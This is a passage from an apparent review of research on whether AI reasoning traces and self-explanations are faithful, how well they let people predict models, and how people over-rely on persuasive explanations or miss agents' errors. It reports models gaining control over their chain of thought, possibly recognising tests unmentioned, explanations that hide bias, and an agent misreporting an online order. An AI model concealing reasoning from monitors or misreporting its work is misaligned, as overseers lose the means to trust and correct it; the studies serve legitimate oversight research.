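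In a small set of cases with an expert cue from those experiments, 73% of the raw traces mentioned the expert. To see how the cue worked, the researchers copied internal numbers from the run without the cue into the run with it and measured how far this restored the original answer. Across seven such tests, they found no specific place in the model where the cue took effect. The traces may be faithful, but their mentions of the expert do not prove it.

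Access to a model's reasoning trace also does not ensure that a judge will assess it correctly. In another experiment, a jury of three OpenAI models rated other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury received the code, the raw reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, it chose the right rating from three options 42% of the time, whereas rating every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across analyses from three models, it rated only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

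In one case, the model wrote that hidden null characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this argument, which is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better judges, but a better judge would not make the trace more faithful.

### What developers disclose

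Anyone can read the raw reasoning of open models such as DeepSeek-R1. The raw reasoning of closed models is not public, so Hao and colleagues left those models out of their study. Ordinary users of closed models therefore see at most a processed trace or a user-facing explanation, and Li and colleagues did not test either of these tiers.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two reasons for withholding a model's raw chain of thought. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. However, developers have shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for specific checks.

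Davies and Bearman compared public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of disclosure:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how often a monitoring system misses harmful behaviour
- how much the reasoning helps that system, compared with watching only the model's actions

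All three companies fully reported the last item and partly reported the other four. A partial rating often meant that a company tested only one subject area or provided summaries instead of raw data. The companies also use different tests, so their results are hard to compare, and outsiders generally can't repeat them.

The planted-cue experiment can reveal that a model has justified an answer it reached for other reasons, but a faithfulness report would need to test for more than this. A model may need to write text to compute its answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Testers look for this by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. The text could also carry information in its exact wording, so testers reword it without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that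 reported a full set of such tests.

Recent disclosures suggest that raw reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring and that the model was much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes there. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, but still readable. It found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

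Readers may need help understanding even raw text. When OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of agents that had misbehaved, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside them. Davies and Bearman presume that the originals were too hard for readers to follow. Anyone who relies on these interpretations is back at the third tier.

### Reading model text as if a person had written it

Even when a model's reasoning is readable, readers may misjudge which parts of it mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 people, almost all of whom had a university degree. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had solved simple school maths problems and written out their reasoning. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning,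 the deleted one had influenced it. The models always produced their most likely next word, so random variation could not cause the change.

Participants saw the reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw how the target would have begun without the right one. One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

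- an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- a sentence about first understanding the components

Most readers would probably pick the restatement, because it contains the number. The right answer is the third option.

Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. The median time spent on a question was 44 seconds, and neither taking longer nor having a science background or experience with AI helped. On half of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but these choices were right only about 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen3's.

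People look for sentences that supply facts or premises, and treat a remark like "let me break this down" as filler. That habit is misleading here because a model generates each word from all the text before it, so such a remark can determine what kind of sentence comes next. But if the sentence restating the 60 metres is removed, the model can still get the number from the original problem.

The same example shows a limit of the test. Deleting a sentence reveals its influence only if no other text supplies the same information, so the model may well have used the restatement. The test also measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, so participants could score badly and still understand why James runs 540 metres a week. Levy and colleagues studied only easy maths problems and two models, and harder problems might give different results.

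The text can still be useful despite their finding, and other evidence indicates that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do. But readers do little better than guessing when they judge which sentence mattered. An auditor who suspects that a model followed a professor's opinion would do better to delete that opinion from both the prompt and the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Users can edit their own prompts, but editing the reasoning requires access to the raw text and a way to restart the model partway through it.

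## Testing whether an explanation lets people predict the model

An explanation can leave out most of a model's reasons and still help someone predict what the model will do next. To test this, researchers change a question and ask a judge, either a person or another language model, to use the explanation to predict the model's new answer. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation supports these predictions. An incomplete explanation can pass the test if it covers the reasons that the chosen changes affect.

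*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed that an explanation should be general, so that it reveals how the model handles inputs other than the one explained, and precise, so that the predictions people draw from it match what the model does. The judge may decline to predict if the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. Later studies also had the judge predict without the explanation, because a judge can often guess the answer anyway, and scored the explanation by how much it improved accuracy. The judge has to predict how the model responds to a changed input, which a counterfactual explanation would state outright.

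### One question in two phases

One question in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no. In the changed question, someone has modified the Oscars to match standard pins in size, shape and weight.

In phase 1, the judge sees the original question, the answer and the changed question. With little else to go on, the judge might repeat the "no". In phase 2, the judge also sees the model's explanation that pins have specific dimensions and weights, that Oscars exist to honour acting, and that the game would probably damage them. A judge who thinks the model's answer depended on shape and weight now switches to "yes".

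If the model answers yes, the judge was wrong in phase 1 and right in phase 2, and the improvement is attributed to the explanation. If the model still answers no, perhaps because of the damage, the explanation has misled the judge by listing several reasons without indicating which one mattered most. A judge who is right on 60 of 100 such questions without explanations and 70 with them has gained 10 percentage points.

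A correct prediction tests the explanation only on the change the tester tried. Suppose the model tends to answer "no" when a question names a celebrity, and the explanation omits this. A judge would not notice the omission unless the tester also changed the name.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth took their questions from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that require background facts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers with a chain of thought or a short post-hoc justification. The researchers then changed each question in seven ways. In three, a language model freely wrote a follow-up question, and the other four were controlled edits inspired by Grice's maxims of conversation.

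In the human study, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers for 50 of the original questions, each with all seven changes. They had to choose yes or no every time and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Change | Example | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| Follow-up by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up by Llama-3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
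| Reversed premise | The modified Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | A good pet, given that it is a wild tiger? | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | Outrunning a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | "Some birds" instead of "all birds" | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could well be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, though some of that increase may come from seeing the same question a second time. On reversed premises, people were right less than half the time, with or without the explanation.

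The volunteers' comments suggest that the explanations helped so little because they often didn't cover the condition that had changed in the question. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and couldn't tell what the model would answer once the conditions were different. Explanations did help when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. One described a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer could work out from this what the model would say about guaranteed lunches.

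In other cases, people first predicted correctly by assuming that the model would be consistent, then switched to the wrong answer because a detail in the explanation sounded important. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison didn't determine the model's next answer.

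### What the language-model judges gained

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Short post-hoc explanations helped them as much as chains of thought did:

| Judge | Mean gain from chains of thought | Mean gain from post-hoc explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| Stronger | 0.149 | 0.156 |

Much of the difference between these gains of 15 to 32 percentage points and the two-point gain for people comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. In the test of GPT-4's chains of thought on follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written, the weaker judge attempted 56.6% of the questions without the explanation and 91.4% with it. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%, but its overall score rose from 47.6%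 to 80.7%, a gain of 33 points. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, half the gain. The explanations mostly made the judge guess more often, much as they made people more confident.

The slight lead of post-hoc explanations is unreliable. In a few rows of the full results, all for post-hoc explanations, the judge is recorded as getting more questions right than it attempted, which is impossible. The judges are also poor substitutes for people, since their yes/no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

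In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a follow-up with a different task, Hong and Roth (2026) found that chains of thought helped prediction much more than post-hoc explanations did. Three small open models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for post-hoc explanations. In one example, the model had reasoned that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. From this, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the eastern office was founded. Without the reasoning, GPT-5-mini had guessed a date.

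The follow-up also tested feature attributions put into words. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but quoting the most influential word made almost no difference. When another language model rewrote the attributions more fluently, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Normalized simulatability gain

The most favourable evidence for models' explanations of themselves comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a judge who already predicts well has less room to improve, and therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

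NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the net share of prediction errors that explanations remove. It is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 0.7250 to 0.8205, so NSG was 0.0955/0.2750, or about 35%.

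Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In six datasets, the models made yes/no predictions from short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, they chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. In six of them, the pairs were real records that differed in at most two features, which avoided impossible combinations such as a 35-year-old who went through menopause after 40. Five language models served as judges, four of which were also among the 18 tested.

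Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and NSG ranging from 11% to 36.5%. The gain also depended on the judge. The weakest, Qwen3-32B, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, from 79.4% to 84.2%. Before they saw the explanations, all five judges expected the model to change its answer too often. Part of the benefit came from reducing this error, which is useful but doesn't require much insight into the model's reasons.

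Explanations addressed to the user, averaging 135 words, gave a higher NSG than raw reasoning averaging 722 words. The result for the Wikipedia passages was the reverse, probably because the tasks differ. A judge reading a patient's record can already see every feature and only needs to know which ones affected the model's answer. With the passages, the judge also benefited from knowing what the model had found in the text, which only the longer reasoning included.

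### Explanations that misled every judge

Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five judges predicted wrongly after reading it. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The count includes cases in which the judges would have been wrong without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading.

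Such an explanation can hide signs of bias. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting the car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle implied that it would drive on again. Anyone checking the model for bias would have found that principle reassuring.

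Explanations were least useful for the Moral Machines dilemmas, where average NSG was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes, and was negative for all four Gemma 3 models. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These low scores could mean that models explain themselves less faithfully when the real reason is awkward, but the datasets differ in many other ways. When models predicted incomes, changes to race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of one explanation, even though its prediction changed when the researchers changed them.

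### Do models know more about themselves than outsiders do?

A sensible explanation might help a judge predict a model's answers even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG was higher with the model's own explanation in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even though some of the other models were stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The judges then had to predict GPT-5.2's answer for an employee who had stayed longer and had more education. All five were right when given GPT-5.2's own explanation and wrong when given Claude's.

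The advantage is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, so the other models' explanations provided 88% as much benefit. In the other families, it was 91% to 95%. The judges could therefore have learned most of the same things from another capable model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each was trained on nearly 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, on as many of the other's. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage, but the outsiders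 in their test had no such training, so the advantage may reflect habits that an outsider could learn from enough examples. An auditor with a large record of a model's decisions may therefore not need the model's self-knowledge.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether one model's explanation carries over to other models. They removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's chain of thought, inserted the rest into another model as if it were that model's own, and checked whether the models agreed. They used five open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

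Agreement on medical calculations rose from 25% to as much as 66%. On a task where models had to work out an instruction from examples, it rose from 54% to 62% when they shared reasoning pieced together from several models. The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical calculations right with no reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

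Training a model can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. After reinforcement learning on the medical task, one small model's reasoning led the other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also tended to prefer the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement, although the study compared only four kinds. Reasoning that transfers well may therefore be persuasive without being right. Pal and colleagues add that models may agree because they share a bias.

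Good transfer to other models can even be a bad sign for someone checking a particular model. In the experiment with Wikipedia passages, Llama's chains of thought raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit evidently came from information about the passage, which is little help in understanding how Llama in particular works.

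### Judges who solve the task themselves

A language model used as a judge may ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. This predicts the other model's answers well if that model is usually correct. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this with judges that predicted the output of text classifiers. They chose texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, which meant a judge that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

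On several datasets, judges scored over 70% when they saw only the task description and the names of the possible labels. To reach 70%, a judge must match at least 20 of every 50 classifier errors, so the judges and classifiers tended to make the same mistakes. Explanations added little. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "board-certified". Another gave words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that label. Judges scored 71.2% on average with either method.

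Subtracting the judge's score without an explanation removes the effect of what the judge already knows, but an explanation can also teach the judge about the task. Researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts by replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_1", so the judge has to learn what the classifier does. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. The best-scoring explanation only named the predicted class, which revealed what each code stood for but not how the classifier decided. They recommend including such an empty explanation as a comparison, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. Their judges had at most 15 billion parameters. Stronger judges might use explanations better, but they may also know the task better, which would leave less for an explanation to add.

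### How 95% accuracy can hide a complete failure

Suppose a bank's rule uses only income and debts, and its model follows the rule for 950 of 1,000 test cases. The other 50 applicants qualify under the rule, but the model refuses them because of their postcode. A judge predicts all 1,000 decisions with no explanation, with one that describes the rule for income and debts exactly, and with one that is vaguer about the rule but mentions the postcode:

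| Explanation | Right on the 950 | Right on the 50 | Overall accuracy | NSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 800 | 0 | 80% | – |
| Income and debts only | 950 | 0 | 95% | 75% |
| Vaguer, but with the postcode | 850 | 50 | 90% | 50% |

The judge is right 95% of the time with the explanation that omits the postcode, but it is wrong in every case where the model departs from its intended behaviour. The explanation's NSG is (0.95 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 75%, about twice the highest overall figure that Mayne and colleagues measured for any model. A developer who chose between the two explanations by this score would pick the one that leaves out the fault.

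The failures are also easy to overlook in a random sample. A sample of 100 would contain about five of the 50, mixed with a real judge's other mistakes. Even with explanations, the best judge in Mayne and colleagues' study was wrong about 16% of the time, which would add about 15 errors to the five about postcodes. If the model broke the rule for only one applicant in 1,000, overall accuracy could be 99.9%, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss the problem 37% of the time. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

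Testers can fix this by reporting accuracy separately for the cases that matter. If the two groups of applicants counted equally, the explanation that omits the postcode would score 50% and the one that includes it would score 94.7%. But testers have to know which group to separate, and they would never find it by randomly changing income and debts.

### Searching for changes worth testing

Karvonen and colleagues automated part of this search. Their software runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and another language model flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A full investigation costs $1–2. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the variables "max" and "min"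 to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

Researchers used the results to test three tools that read a model's internal activations, including sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, and none of the tools made it more accurate than reading the conversation alone. Models were also trained on the explanations from these investigations and then explained themselves. These self-explanations helped weak judges but misled strong ones, because they contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

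Anyone who can run the model can make the change and see the result without an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat their test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can answer by editing a prompt. For example, a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. An explanation would be most valuable in such cases, but a tester could not easily check the judge's prediction.

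## How short or persuasive accounts affect trust and error detection

Most people who read an explanation of an AI model's answer decide whether to accept the answer without changing the input and running the model again. Whether they catch an error depends on how closely they read the explanation and whether a close reading would reveal the error.

### When checking is worth the effort

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people check an AI's explanation when checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves and avoiding a mistake is worth that effort. Otherwise they accept the answer. On this view, over-reliance can be a sensible response to an explanation that takes too long to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. When an AI system communicates in a cumbersome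 way, its users either check less or spend longer checking than the task would have taken.

A shorter explanation costs less to check, so more people should check it. Suppose a bank employee reviews AI decisions, and the average cost per case in minutes is

cost = t + p · d · w + p · (1 − d) · L

Here t is the time spent reading, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, and d is the share of its errors that reading reveals. When the employee finds an error, deciding the case from scratch takes w minutes. A missed error costs L minutes to repair later. Let p be 0.2, w be 10 and L be 30:

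| What the employee does | Reading time | Errors found | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 0% | 6.0 |
| Decides every case from scratch | – | – | 10.0 |
| Reads a full record | 7 | 90% | 9.4 |
| Reads a short account that reveals most errors | 1 | 60% | 4.6 |
| Reads a short account that hides most errors | 1 | 10% | 6.6 |

The full record reveals the most errors, but reading it takes more time overall than accepting every answer and repairing the errors. If a missed error took 60 minutes to repair, accepting everything would take an average of 12 minutes per case, and reading the full record would take 10. The short account that reveals most errors is the best choice for either repair time.

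The last two rows show the difficulty with shortening an account. The employee can see an account's length before reading it, but not how many errors it hides. Both short accounts therefore look equally quick to check, even though one is worse than no account.

### Persuasive explanations of right and wrong answers

Readers can quickly judge whether an explanation is fluent and coherent, but an explanation for a wrong answer can be both. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite an experiment in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Their own experiment tested persuasive explanations that supported the AI's actual predictions.

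The 320 participants read short profiles and judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil would pass a class. Each judged 20 cases, rated their confidence and then learned the right answer. A quarter saw only a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. The rest also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or one described in the prompt as "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". For a 28-year-old executive, the neutral version listed her job, degree and investment gains, while the propaganda version described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

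The explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but adding rhetoric did not strengthen the effect. The only clearly significant difference was between neutral explanations and no explanation. Reliance seemed to decline with the propaganda version, perhaps because its exaggeration put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), and the researchers found no evidence that the explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

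It may seem odd that people followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. In a yes/no task, the change in accuracy is

q · a − (1 − q) · b

where q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the rise in how often people follow it when it is right, and b is the rise when it is wrong. If q is 0.7, a rise of 3 percentage points on right answers and 7 on wrong ones cancels out exactly. Marusich and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind in an exploratory analysis, where reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. Fewer people also beat the AI's accuracy with the two persuasive styles (22.5% and 23.8%) than with neutral explanations (31.2%) or none (30.0%), although these differences could be chance.

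In the published examples, the stated reasons also changed with the style, although GPT-4o made the same prediction about the executive each time. Her profile included her race and sex, which the neutral explanation left out. The persuasive version said that being white and born in the United States might have given her advantages, and the propaganda version mentioned both race and sex. None of the three explanations is evidence of what influenced the prediction, but an auditor who read only the neutral one would have had less reason to test for race.

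### Detail and tone

Ordinary differences in wording can also change people's minds. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people judge 24 statements, half factual and half opinions. Participants used a slider to rate their belief in each statement from 0% to 100%, read an AI's answer and could then change their rating. The answers were either brief, with one fact and one citation, or detailed, with at least two facts, at least two citations and some statistics. Their tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or assertive ("Undoubtedly").

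| Tone | Average movement towards the AI's view | Influence that people reported (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 56.7 |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 63.1 |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 61.9 |

Extra detail moved people an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's view. Detail and a neutral tone also made people more likely to change sides, but an assertive tone had no significant advantage over hedging here. The researchers noticed that their language model hedged only when asked, so its default tone was also the most persuasive.

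People can reasonably be swayed by additional facts, so the effect of detail doesn't necessarily mean they were gullible. The effect of tone is harder to justify, because the researchers changed the tone without changing the content. Every AI answer to a factual question was correct, so a hedge didn't indicate a less reliable answer, and the experiment can't show whether detail or tone makes errors harder to catch. Even after reading the correct answers, people judged one in five factual statements wrongly. In about 10% of all trials, they misread which side the AI had taken.

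Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, studied 200 people who used a classifier that labels the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the classifier seemed to people, but not how often they predicted its output correctly. When the classifier was made more random, people predicted it less accurately but felt it was just as predictable. People who trusted the classifier more tended to predict it less accurately.

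### Source documents next to the explanation

Instead of relying on the AI's account of a claim, readers can look at evidence about the claim itself. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use such evidence alongside explanations. (This is the experiment on trust and agreement that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints, so the two are not independent findings.)

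The 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and it was wrong on half of the claims. Participants could click to open the two documents it had used, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group got an explanation of the verdict that quoted the documents. For the windmill, the explanation cited a passage saying that a turbine on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. Another group got an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third group got only the verdict and percentage stated in words.

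| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

As the cost-benefit account would predict, people who had a summary of the evidence opened fewer documents (first row). The type of explanation made no significant difference to the other two rows, so reading less did little measurable harm. Warren and colleagues suggest that mismatches between an explanation and the evidence are easier to spot when the explanation quotes the evidence. Participants also said they based their decisions on the evidence more often than on anything else. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside websites only 10–28% of the time, so having the documents on the same screen probably helped.

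All three groups could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much this evidence improved their decisions. Doing more research is also a weaker response than finding the error, and participants chose it for over a quarter of the correct verdicts. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

Readers can use source documents to check a model's answer, but not the model's reason for giving it. For example, documents confirming a loan applicant's debts would not show whether her postcode affected the model's decision.

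### Two assessments from one model

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested the effect of showing people more of how an AI had reached its advice. The 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, using photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group also received written explanations. The model was right about 75% of the cars.

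Appropriate reliance, measured here as the share of right decisions, rose from 61.8% with the bare verdict to 66.9% with the separate assessments and explanations together:

| | Verdict only | Separate assessments and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

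People followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, these changes account for the whole 5.1-point gain in accuracy (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1). The gain therefore came from following the AI more often, and people became worse at catching its errors. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, more than the average in any group. If the AI had been right only 45% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have slightly lowered accuracy.

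Showing the separate assessments affected people's decisions when the assessments agreed with each other, but changed almost nothing when the assessments disagreed. For cars where they agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not make the verdict more likely to be correct. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, but readers may have treated them as independent evidence.

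In the income and biography tasks, people saw how the AI did on similar cases, which was evidence about its reliability and warned them of errors. The car buyers saw only more of the AI's outputs and had no feedback from which to learn what disagreement meant. In a system where disagreement does predict errors, telling users so might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

### Checking the work of an agent

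Checking is especially laborious for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that uses a web browser may visit dozens of pages and leave a long record of actions, comments and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check such records in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants gave tasks to an agent called Magentic-UI and reviewed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the agent's record that it had added three items to an online food order,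 although the shopping basket contained only two of them. Participants found the records long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

The researchers then designed three shorter views:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a written answer with a brief justification and links to screenshots, called the citation view
- a specification, which listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, marked whether the agent had met them, and stated the assumptions it had made

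Twelve people, eight of them from the first experiment, used each view to judge three finished tasks. The agent had got two of the three wrong. Participants could always consult the full record.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the agent had failed | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the agent had succeeded | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

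People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart makes such errors easier to miss because it shows a sensible plan but not how badly the agent carried out a step. In a flowchart, the steps for working out the aquarium savings look the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it, but a list of assumptions can include the guess.

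The 39% and 65% figures represent only 9 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The tasks also differed between the views and may not have been equally hard. People using the specification took longer and consulted the full record more often. The results are a reason to test the specification further, but they don't establish that it works better.

Participants wanted an overview that let them open the details, so the researchers built one for the third experiment. It put the specification below the agent's full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary record. The agent had failed at two of the tasks in each set.

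| | Ordinary record | Linked specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages are possible only if people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted two correct answers with the new interface that they had rejected with the ordinary record. The new interface made checking faster but did not help people find more errors. It also seems to have made them more confident about the errors they missed, though this is uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors in each condition.

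The check marks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled in the specification by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the interface marked it as met. A list of requirements is a useful guide to what needs checking, but check marks based on the agent's claims don't verify that it met them. Participants also couldn't confirm that the agent had looked everywhere it should have.

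### Linking each claim to its calculation

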